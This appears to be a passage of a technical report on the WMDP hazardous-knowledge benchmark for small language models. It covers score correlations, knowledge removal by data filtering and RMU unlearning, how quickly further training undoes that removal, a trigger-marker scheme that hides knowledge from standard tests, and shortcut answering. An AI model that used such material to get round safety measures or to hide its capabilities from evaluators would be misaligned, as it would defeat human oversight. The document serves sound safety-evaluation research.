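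The unlearning paper also reports accuracy on three groups of MMLU subjects (economics, law and physics), with 2,771 questions in all. For 16 of the 43 small models, the average of the three accuracies correlates at about 0.93 with WMDP-Bio and 0.90 with WMDP-Cyber. The general score's correlations for the same 16 models are 0.91 and 0.82.

Scores in those subjects predict both WMDP scores well, even though none of the subjects has much to do with viruses or hacking. Small models therefore seem to differ mostly in how much exam-style knowledge of any kind they have learned. If the main difference were how much biology or security text they had been trained on, economics scores would be poor predictors. With only 16 models, though, it could be chance that these subjects predict WMDP scores better than the general score does.

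Scores on the four MMLU subjects closest to WMDP (virology, college biology, computer security and college computer science) might track WMDP scores even better than overall MMLU scores do, but a limited search found no source that reports them for a wide range of small models.

Scores on single MMLU subjects would also be imprecise. Many subjects have only 100 to 150 questions, and a score of 60% on 100 questions has a margin of error of almost 10 points either way. If models' true scores in such a subject had a standard deviation of 10 points, the small number of questions would add random error of about 5 points, so even a subject that matched WMDP perfectly would show a correlation of only about 0.90. The full MMLU could correlate more closely with WMDP than the matching subject does simply because it is a hundred times longer.

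Dombrowski and colleagues provide a small check on later models. They also gave their models 100 harmless trivia questions, which Claude 3.5 Haiku graded.

| Model | Trivia grade | Bio | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.80 | 57 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.87 | 67 | 41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.89 | 66 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 73 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.93 | 75 | 53 |

Biology scores closely follow the trivia grade. The two largest models have the same grade but differ by 7 points on WMDP-Cyber, so the general measure again captures less of what is tested in cybersecurity than in biology.

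### Models that depart from the line

Chance in the choice of WMDP questions accounts for only about a sixth of the squared residuals. The rest must come from differences between models or from the way the tests measure them. The table lists all the Phi models and some of the models with the largest residuals.

| Model | Bio residual | Cyber residual |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 4B | +8.3 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, Meta's version | +7.9 | +5.2 |
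| WizardLM-2 7B | +7.2 | +1.6 |
| Yi 6B | +6.0 | +4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | −4.8 | −5.0 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | −5.7 | −4.2 |
| Phi-1.5 | −2.2 | −4.3 |
| Phi-2 | −2.6 | −3.8 |
| Phi-3-mini, 4K | +3.7 | +3.2 |
| Phi-3-mini, 128K | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| Phi-3-small, 8K | −1.2 | −3.1 |
| Phi-3-small, 128K | −0.4 | −1.0 |

A positive residual is not a reliable sign of unusual hazardous knowledge. Meta's instruct version of Llama 3 8B lies 7.9 points above the biology line, but OpenChat's version of the same pretrained model lies 2.1 points below it. OpenChat's training raised the general score by about 4 points and left the biology score almost 4 points lower. The 10-point gap between the two residuals is unlikely to reflect an equally large difference in virology knowledge. The residuals of the four instruct versions of Gemma 7B, which also share one pretrained model, range from −3.4 to +3.5.

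Residuals also depend on the comparison score. Qwen1.5 4B's biology residual falls from +8.3 to +0.8 when the average of MMLU economics, law and physics replaces the general score. InternLM2 7B's moves from −4.8 to +3.6, and Yi-1.5 9B's from +1.5 to −5.3. Qwen1.5 4B evidently looked unusual because it was weak on common-sense tests for a model with that much factual knowledge.

The Phi models are the obvious place to look for WMDP scores that don't follow MMLU scores. Microsoft trained the early ones largely on synthetic text written in the style of textbooks, and the later ones on a mix of synthetic text and heavily filtered web pages. A model trained on textbook-style text might do well on exams like MMLU but lack the specialist knowledge that WMDP tests.

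The data only weakly support this. The six Phi models average 0.5 points below the line in biology and 1.7 points below it in cybersecurity, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. Phi-1.5 and Phi-2 are about 4 points below the line in cybersecurity, which would fit a training set with little text about attacks. But the 4K version of Phi-3-mini is above the line in both subjects.

Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, was trained on curated data but still scored 60.3% on WMDP's biology section, against 48.8% for the similarly sized Gemma 1.1 2B. The curated data seem to have raised general and hazardous knowledge together. Raising only general knowledge requires deliberately removing the hazardous knowledge.

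**Training on code.** Models specialised in coding give clearer evidence that the training mix matters. The nine in the unlearning paper with up to 10 billion parameters are on average 5 points above the cybersecurity line. CodeQwen1.5 7B is 10.9 points above it, mostly because its general score is lower, at 47.0 compared with 59.1 for the ordinary Qwen1.5 7B. Its WMDP-Cyber score is also slightly lower than the ordinary model's. A large residual can therefore mean that a model has lost general ability while its cybersecurity knowledge stayed about the same.

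Contamination, where a model sees test questions and answers in training, can raise its score without giving it the knowledge being tested. MMLU has been public since 2020 and WMDP since March 2024. All 43 models appeared before WMDP or within about three months of it, so leaked MMLU questions are the more likely problem in this sample. A leak of MMLU questions would raise a model's general score and push the model below the line. The effect would be small because MMLU is one of 11 tests in the general score. Inflating a model's MMLU score by 11 points would add one point to its general score and lower its biology residual by about 1.5.

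Leaked questions don't seem to have changed MMLU's overall ranking of models much. *Uncheatable Eval* measures how well models compress scientific papers and code, where memorised exam answers don't help. Among the 80 base models it tested, those that compressed better also tended to score higher on MMLU (rank correlation 0.88). Individual models could still have gained from a leak.

Newer models may well have been trained on leaked WMDP questions, and residuals would be a weak way to detect this. If a model that normally gets 60% had memorised 5% of the biology questions, its score would rise by 2 points, well within the usual scatter. It would have to memorise about one question in six to produce a residual of +7. A better check is to reword the questions and shuffle their options, then see whether the model's score falls more than those of models released before March 2024.

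### Predicting a missing score

Suppose a small model has a general score of 60 and nobody has run WMDP on it. The lines give 60.9% in biology and 40.3% in cybersecurity. For a single new model, the margin must cover both the scatter around the line and the uncertainty in the line itself:

margin = t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the typical distance from the line, x the new model's general score and x̄ the average of the n models. The factor t is about 2.02 for 43 models. The 95% prediction intervals are

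- **WMDP-Bio:** 60.9 ± 7.2, or about 54% to 68%
- **WMDP-Cyber:** 40.3 ± 5.5, or about 35% to 46%

Predicting a small model's score only from its resemblance to the other 43 models leaves a margin of about 15 points either way in biology and 9 in cybersecurity. Using its general knowledge score as well halves the biology margin and cuts the cybersecurity margin by about 40%. The prediction is then good enough to catch a broken test run or to rank a model of 2 billion parameters against one of 8 billion, but it can't replace running the benchmark, which has a margin of less than 3 points.

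A model's biology score is a better guide to its cybersecurity score than the general score is. The two WMDP parts have a correlation of 0.91 across the 43 models, and the line

WMDP-Cyber = 0.538 × WMDP-Bio + 7.5

has a margin of about 3.9 points. It works less well outside that sample. For Qwen2.5 7B, released a few months later, it predicts 48% in cybersecurity, and the actual score is 53%. For the frontier model Grok 4.6, it predicts 56% instead of 90%.

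MMLU scores can also be used to roughly estimate the missing scores from 2025. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* lists MMLU scores of 60.9% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 74.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. A straight line between these two models' WMDP scores gives a simple way to convert MMLU scores to WMDP scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 66.7% on MMLU, the line predicts 70% in biology and 46% in cybersecurity, while Dombrowski and colleagues measured 73% and 46%.

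Mistral's Ministral 3 3B, a base model from December 2025, scores 70.7% on MMLU. On the same line, that corresponds to about 73% in biology and 50% in cybersecurity, compared with 66% and 40% for Llama 3.2 3B from 2024. The margins are at least as wide as those above, because the conversion is based on two models and combines base models' MMLU scores with instruct models' WMDP scores from another source.

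Gemma 2 9B has an MMLU score of 71.3%, which converts to about 50% on WMDP-Cyber. Its actual WMDP-Cyber score is 58%, and the 8-point difference is larger than the usual scatter, which adds to the doubts about that score.

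## Small models trained or edited to lack hazardous knowledge

A small model's WMDP score normally follows its general knowledge, but developers can deliberately lower the score while barely changing the model's MMLU score. They can leave hazardous documents out of the training data or edit a finished model so that it no longer shows hazardous knowledge. Either method can reduce the WMDP score substantially.

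Li and colleagues edited Zephyr-7B with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method they published with WMDP. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data and compared them with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data. Each pair of figures in the table gives the score without removal, then the score with it.

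| Model | Method | Bio | Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| 6.9B research model | Weak filter | 52.8 → 41.2 | | 44.9 → 44.8 |
| 6.9B research model | Strong filter | 52.8 → 39.9 | | 44.9 → 43.2 |

These drops are much larger than the usual prediction error. An ordinary small model's biology score is within about 7 points of the value predicted from its general knowledge score, while filtering lowered biology scores by 12 or 13 points and RMU lowered them by 32. If a model has a normal MMLU score but its biology score is more than about 10 points below the expected value, deliberate removal is a plausible explanation, once refusals and a faulty set-up are ruled out.

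A low score alone doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone. A model that never saw the material has to learn it from scratch, while an edited model may still retain most of it. Training can also hide knowledge without removing any. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes training a model to answer hazardous questions only when its reply opens with a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. A standard test would miss this knowledge. The marker is a safeguard only if a company's server controls it, so it would not protect a model that anyone can download. A low score for an open-weight model therefore needs a note on how the developer achieved it.

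### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained their models on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and instruction-following examples. The only hazardous material they filtered out was about biology.

The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which Llama 3.3 70B extracted from papers that Li and colleagues had collected for unlearning. It flagged 8.4% of the web documents. On labelled test documents, it flagged 98% of the relevant ones, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. In the second stage, a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, checks the flagged documents and puts the harmless ones back.

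The strong filter skips the second stage and drops everything the list flags. The weak filter does the same with the web text but uses both stages on the last 50 billion tokens, which lowers the share of documents removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models' lower scores are not due to less training.

After correction for guessing, the strong filter removed 46% of the biology score and the weak filter 42%. The weak filter did not visibly lower scores on MMLU or on three tests of common sense and reading. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, slightly more than the choice of questions would explain.

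Neither filter brought the standard WMDP-Bio score down to chance, partly because models can answer many of the questions from clues in the options. On a revised set that never shows the model the options together, the strong filter did reduce the score to chance. Knowledge of general biology, which the filter is meant to keep, probably helps with other questions in the standard set.

A filtered model might also score poorly because the filter removed practice with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on a revised version of WMDP-Bio, so the gap between them stayed the same, which shows that the filtered model knew less.

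These models are weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and its MMLU score of 45% is at least 16 points below those reported for Llama 3.1 8B. Filtering affects only what a model has stored, so the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the prompt included one.

In an Anthropic experiment, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*) used a classifier to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on MMLU, code or prose. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the filter removed a third of its measured knowledge. Anthropic describes the model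 as medium-sized but gives no parameter count, which makes the result hard to compare with the others.

The experiment also showed that filters are hard to judge in advance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to spot harmful text, did best of the classifiers on artificial test documents. But when the researchers added a prompted classifier as a second check, the trained model's hazardous knowledge went up slightly. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

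**Filtering single tokens.** *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless article could stay in without its unwanted parts. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to keep biology.

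At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their MMLU scores fell slightly in biology but did not fall in subjects outside biology and medicine. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model did, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

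Medicine is a much broader subject than the material in WMDP and may be easier for a classifier to recognise. The 2026 filtering experiments described here all use stand-ins like this for hazardous knowledge, so *Deep Ignorance* is still the best source of WMDP scores for small filtered models.

### Unlearning with RMU

Each layer of a model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. RMU scrambles the activations for hazardous text and leaves the others unchanged.

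It needs two collections of text. The hazardous one consists of the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions and selected passages from GitHub, a site for sharing code. The ordinary one comes from Wikipedia. Let M_old(t) be the original model's activations for token t at a chosen layer, and M_new(t) those of the model being edited. The first loss term, which training tries to make small, is

L_forget = average over hazardous tokens of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

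Here u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, and c sets how far to push along it. Minimising this term drives the activations for all hazardous text towards the same large, meaningless list of numbers, which later layers can't make sense of. The second term is

L_retain = average over ordinary tokens of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

It penalises any change in how the model processes ordinary text. The full loss is

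L = L_forget + α · L_retain

where α sets how much weight to give to preserving the model's other abilities. RMU changes the weights in only three layers.

On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut the chance-corrected score by 84% in biology and 83% in cybersecurity, and lowered the MMLU score by one point. Three older methods did much worse. SCRUB, the best of them in biology, lowered the biology score only to 43.8% and the MMLU score by 7 points.

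Scores in virology and computer security fell sharply, while those in college biology and college computer science held up. The MMLU average dropped only slightly because virology and computer security are just two of its 57 subjects. A model that does well on MMLU overall but unusually badly in these two subjects may have been edited, so evaluators can use these scores as a check.

RMU and the filter from O'Brien and colleagues both rely on papers that Li and colleagues used to write the biology questions. A low WMDP-Bio score could therefore exaggerate how much related knowledge the model lacks. For RMU, there is some evidence against this, since Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell about as much on 122 more sensitive questions that Li and colleagues kept private.

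### Later unlearning results

Newer methods have pushed scores a little closer to chance, mostly on the same 2023 model.

- *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports that Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell by less than a point, from 58.90% to 58.05%. The method redirects activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Someone who downloads the weights can simply run them without it.
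- *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) brings the same model to 26.0% in cybersecurity, below RMU's 28.2%. On a combined measure of forgetting and general ability it comes out marginally behind RMU, at 0.674 against 0.677, so the extra forgetting seems to have cost some general ability.
- *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports lower scores than RMU in both biology and cybersecurity for Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

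It is doubtful whether going from 28% to 26% is an improvement at all. An ideal method would leave alone the harmless knowledge that 20 of the 128 checked cybersecurity questions test, such as which command compresses a file. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* uses this to estimate the lowest score worth aiming for with Gemma 2 9B, which starts at 58%. If the model keeps its 58% on the harmless questions and guesses on the rest, it gets

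(108 × 25 + 20 × 58) / 128 ≈ 30%

The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, which starts at 44%, gives 28%. RMU's score is almost exactly that, and the two newer scores are lower. The true figure is probably above 28%, because the harmless questions are also fairly basic. A method that lowers the score to 25% has most likely removed knowledge it was not meant to remove.

### How well the removal lasts

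A modest amount of further training has often restored knowledge that researchers edited out of a finished model. Ataee and Triantafillou tested 11 edited copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The original averages 57% across biology and cybersecurity, so a copy that falls to chance has lost 32 points. After further training, the copy edited with RMU regained 27 points and one edited with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some copies regained little, because their general abilities had collapsed or because the editing had hardly changed them.

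Filtering lasts longer than editing in every direct comparison here, though the size of the advantage varies widely. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models edited with circuit breaking, a more recent method than RMU, could withstand. Editing could also wear off by accident, because further training on unrelated text quickly undid it. The same training did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

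In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model edited with RMU returned to the level of an unfiltered model within 13 million tokens of training on relevant text, while a strictly filtered model took 92 million, about seven times as many. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, document filtering resisted such retraining only 1.5 times as long as RMU, but token filtering resisted it 13 times as long.

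O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 300 million tokens is a high barrier. Anyone who can retrain a model briefly could continue for longer at little extra cost, and the researchers think suitable text would be harder to obtain than computing power. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also disputes that these models' resistance comes only from the missing information.

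Another reason to expect less from filtering in stronger models is that they may need less data to relearn what was removed. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld data on particular skills during training and later restored it. In one experiment, they removed most text about the programming language Rust from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. When they restored the text, the model learned the skill with a small fraction of the data it would have needed from the start. For most of the skills they studied, that fraction shrank as the model improved at everything else.

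This fits with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering has more effect in larger models. A better model falls further behind its unfiltered counterpart on the withheld subject, but needs less training to catch up once it gets the data. A current small model is much more capable overall than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so it might learn the filtered biology sooner. Nobody appears to have tested this with WMDP.

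Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined the two approaches during training. They filtered out medical documents and, at regular intervals, used some of them to train the model to predict medical text worse. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the model's performance took 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Applying RMU to the filtered model instead raised the amount by only about half.

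Both amounts were tiny, at 2.1 million tokens against 0.1 million. They are not comparable with O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts medical papers. A model can improve at that by picking up the papers' style before it learns many facts.

### Cost and side effects

| | Data filtering | Unlearning with RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | The developer, before training | Anyone with the weights |
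| Extra computing | Under 1% of a training run | A short further training run |
| Biology score removed, after correction for guessing | 42% to 46% | 84% |
| Change in MMLU | −0.1 to −1.7 points | −1.0 point |
| Main side effect | Loses harmless text on related subjects | Sharp drop in virology and computer security |
| Durability | Better, but limited | Poor |

The filtering figures are from *Deep Ignorance* and the RMU figures from Zephyr-7B, so the rows compare different models as well as different methods.

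Filtering adds little computing for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. The most compute-intensive version O'Brien and colleagues tested added 0.83% to the computing needed for training and took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. Applying filtering to an existing model means training it again from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues did all their training runs under a computing contract worth $476,000, and their models were well below the standard of current ones. For an existing model, RMU is far cheaper and lowers the score more than filtering does.

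RMU's poor durability matters less when a company keeps the model on its own server. Once the weights are public, durability matters more than the initial score, so a model trained on filtered data that scores 40% may be safer to release than an edited model that scores 31%.

When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, hazardous answers became harder to elicit than with either safeguard alone. Circuit breaking also stopped the models from using hazardous information in the prompt, but a combined attack still defeated every version they tested.

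### What developers disclose

The small models with well-documented removal of hazardous knowledge are research models. The Center for AI Safety published the RMU version of Zephyr-7B with its scores before and after unlearning, and O'Brien and colleagues released their models trained on filtered and unfiltered data.

Developers of widely used models say much less about their filtering. Rathi and Radford write that most leading companies do some basic filtering for safety, citing the technical reports for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 among their examples. O'Brien and colleagues looked at what several companies, including Google and Meta, had said about filtering out harmful content, and found that none had explained exactly what it removed, how, how much, or how it checked the result. Neither group of researchers lists Microsoft's Phi or Alibaba's Qwen, but neither claims that its list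 is complete.

"Harmful content" may not include weapons knowledge, since companies also use the term for abusive or toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text from its training data, and found it only slightly harder to retrain for harmful behaviour than an unfiltered model. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

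The 2023 and 2024 scores show no sign of effective filtering for biology. The lowest biology residual listed earlier was −5.7 points, about half the drop the weak filter caused. For newer small models, there are too few scores to tell.

Developers of some specialised biology models disclose more about what they leave out of the training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

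OpenAI's gpt-oss is too large to count as small, but it has one of the more specific statements about data filtering among general-purpose open models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes its model card, in which OpenAI reports filtering the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The 120-billion-parameter version still scored 86.3% on WMDP-Bio in Meta's tests. OpenAI may have aimed at more dangerous material than WMDP covers, or the model may have learned the answers from the remaining data. A model therefore needs to be tested on WMDP-Bio even if its developer reports filtering for biosecurity.

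## What a high or low score shows about usable knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions right. Qwen1.5 1.8B scores 45.2%, slightly less than this method, which requires no knowledge of biology. Evaluators should check how much of a score could come from such shortcuts before it informs a decision to release a model. Harder tests show whether the model can use what it knows, and trials with people show whether its help makes a difference in practice.

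### Answering without the question

The usual way to look for shortcuts is to delete the question and show the model only the options. Here are the options of an invented question:

> A. The paint was too cold.
> B. The wood was oak.
> C. Moisture trapped in the wood pushed the paint away from the surface as it dried out.
> D. The brush was new.

Most people would choose C because it is the longest option and the only one that explains anything, which is a fault in the test. Someone who knows about paint could also choose C by working out that the question was probably why the paint peeled and then answering it, which is not a fault in the test.

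O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the answer options from WMDP-Bio without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.8%). If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20 questions, or one in 64. Llama 3.3's score is unlikely to come from memorised answers, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP was public.

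Some shortcuts can be found without running a model. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a paper on video tests, uses five simple rules: choosing the longest option, the shortest, the one that shares the most words with the question, the one least like the others, or the one most like them. If several options tie and one of them is correct, the rule earns one point divided by the number of tied options. O'Brien and colleagues looked for shortcuts only in the biology questions, so these rules would be worth trying on WMDP-Cyber too.

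It is harder to tell a shortcut from a sensible inference. *BenchMarker* (2026) has three models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. Another model compares their guesses with the real question. *BenchMarker* reports a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong. According to *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models that answered MMLU questions correctly from the options alone had inferred the original question 77% of the time, compared with 13% when they answered wrongly.

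The 405 biology questions are probably a mixture of the two kinds. On these questions, strict filtering of the training data cut the chance-corrected score of O'Brien and colleagues' model from 64% to 32%. On the other 868, it cut the score from 24% to 13%. If the model had answered the 405 questions from length and wording alone, removing biology documents from its training would hardly have changed its score. These questions, almost a third of WMDP-Bio, therefore measure some knowledge, though the benchmark's raw scores overstate what models know.

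### Small models on the revised question sets

O'Brien and colleagues made two revised sets. The "robust" set leaves out the 405 questions and keeps the other 868 in their usual form. The "verified cloze" set has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options. Instead, the software picks the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length. This can't work for options such as "all of the above", so the researchers used OpenAI's o3 to find and remove 197 questions that depend on seeing the options.

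All the scores below come from O'Brien and colleagues and are percentages.

| Model | All questions | The 405 | Robust | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 67.3 | 86.7 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, instruct | 66.4 | 87.7 | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | 63.9 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 38.1 |
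| Gemma 3 4B, base | 61.0 | 79.5 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Unfiltered research model, 6.9B | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |

Apart from the two Gemma 3 rows, scores for that family are lacking, as noted earlier. Google released Gemma 3 4B in March 2025. Its instruct version scores no higher in biology than Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model from 2024 that scored 66% in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests.

All seven models lose between 8 and 10 points on the robust set, and their order doesn't change. The original questions therefore rank small models about as well as the robust ones do, but they are less useful for measuring how much a model knows. After correction for guessing, Llama 3.1 8B scores 63% on the full set, 53% on the robust set and 28% on the cloze set.

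The cloze score is probably too low, because the method gives no credit when a model's most likely wording of the correct answer differs from the benchmark's. A reasonable reading uses the cloze score as a low estimate of the model's knowledge and the original score as a high one.

Changing the order of the options is another strict check. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, gave Google's first Gemma 2B instruct model every WMDP-Bio question with the options in all 24 possible orders. The model scored 44.0% in the standard order but answered only 13.5% of the questions correctly in all 24. The usual correction for guessing, applied to the 44.0% score, would have suggested that it knew the answers to 25%. Reordering doesn't detect shortcuts based on wording, though, such as choosing the longest option, because the same option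 is longest in every order.

### Harder tests in biology

Most WMDP-Bio questions test knowledge of published facts. Laboratory work also depends on practical knowledge that people seldom write down, such as how to tell why an experiment failed. The research organisation SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure this practical knowledge. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

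According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of almost six years of research experience wrote more than 500 questions for the test, based on their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322, 101 of them without pictures. It also excluded a small part of virology that it considered too hazardous.

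In the multiple-choice version, each question has between four and ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others. With m statements, there are 2^m − 1 possible selections, so a random selection is right once in 15 times with four statements and once in 1,023 with ten. The chance correction for WMDP doesn't apply, and a score of 20% is far above guessing.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave them only questions in their own areas. The answer key reflects what several specialists agreed on, and a single specialist often misses some of that. Some answers may also be wrong, since SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently gave answers that differed from the key. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. By April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert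 scores on SecureBio's question-based tests.

A limited search found no VCT score for a model with 1 to 10 billion parameters. The closest in size with a score is Code World Model, which has 32 billion. Meta found that it roughly matched the experts on the 101 text-only questions. It scored 78.1% on WMDP-Bio, 14 points more than Gemma 3 4B. Small models with WMDP-Bio scores in the sixties would presumably score below the experts on VCT, but a single larger model is weak evidence for that.

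SecureBio has since revised VCT and added other tests. The AI company Reflection used four of them before it released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The figures are from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Test | Subject | Text questions | Expert reference | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 200 | 33% | 48.5% |
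| VCT, revised | Virology troubleshooting | 107 | 21.1% | 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with dangerous pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge, open answers | 96 | 14% | 37.9% |

These tests leave frontier models much more room to improve than WMDP-Bio, where they already score about 90%. But the tests may be too hard to tell small models apart. If a small model gets almost everything wrong, its score shows that it is well below the experts but can't distinguish it from other weak models.

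A low score on a harder test can also be misleading. Some models Reflection tested copied a stray dollar sign from the answer instructions, and the software would have treated their answers as missing if Reflection hadn't removed the sign. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company's released open models scored about 0% on a set of long-form biology questions, compared with about 20% for human experts. The models had refused every question, so the score doesn't show that they lacked the knowledge.

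### Completing tasks in cybersecurity

To answer a multiple-choice question, the model only has to recognise the relevant fact among the listed options. Practical tasks don't come with options, so the model has to select which of the many facts it has learned applies, carry out a series of steps with real software, and detect when one has failed.

Errors also add up over a series of steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time. If it can't correct mistakes, it finishes 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of attempts. If it has the same knowledge but notices every failure and can retry each step once, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it finishes about 90% of attempts.

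*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured both knowledge and practical performance. Capture-the-flag challenges are training exercises in which players search a deliberately vulnerable system for hidden text. The researchers extracted 1,996 pieces of technical knowledge from more than 1,000 published solutions and wrote one multiple-choice and one open-ended question about each. They tested five models on these questions, including Llama 3 and GPT-4. The models did well when the right answer was among the options but poorly when they had to work out for themselves which technique suited a situation.

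The researchers then built a system that looks up relevant knowledge for the model and gives it better tools. This raised the number of challenges solved from 39 to 73 out of 100. They did not retrain the model, so its WMDP-Cyber score would not have changed. A knowledge score doesn't measure how much a model could do with good tools, and people who download an open model choose its tools.

WMDP-Cyber is still useful for testing small models because most of them score far below the maximum, whereas the best models now answer almost every question correctly on many multiple-choice security tests (*CyberCertBench*, 2026). Small models that know too little to recognise a technique are unlikely to think of it unaided, though they might find it with a search tool.

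The same gap between answering questions and carrying out tasks appears in biology. Beam ranked first among 13 open models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but eleventh on a DNA design task that it had to complete with software. The design task had only ten targets, so the exact rank means little, but inferring one result from the other would still be a mistake.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

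A model that completes tasks on a computer may still not help a person in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial so far of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models, and the other 77 people could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

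The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The main outcome was whether a person completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

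| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Ratio 1.25, p = 0.059 |
| Typical task, all data combined | | | Ratio 1.42, 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

A ratio above 1 means that the group with models did better. On the main outcome, the groups differed by one person, and the interval extends from a large disadvantage for the group with models to more than double the success rate. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

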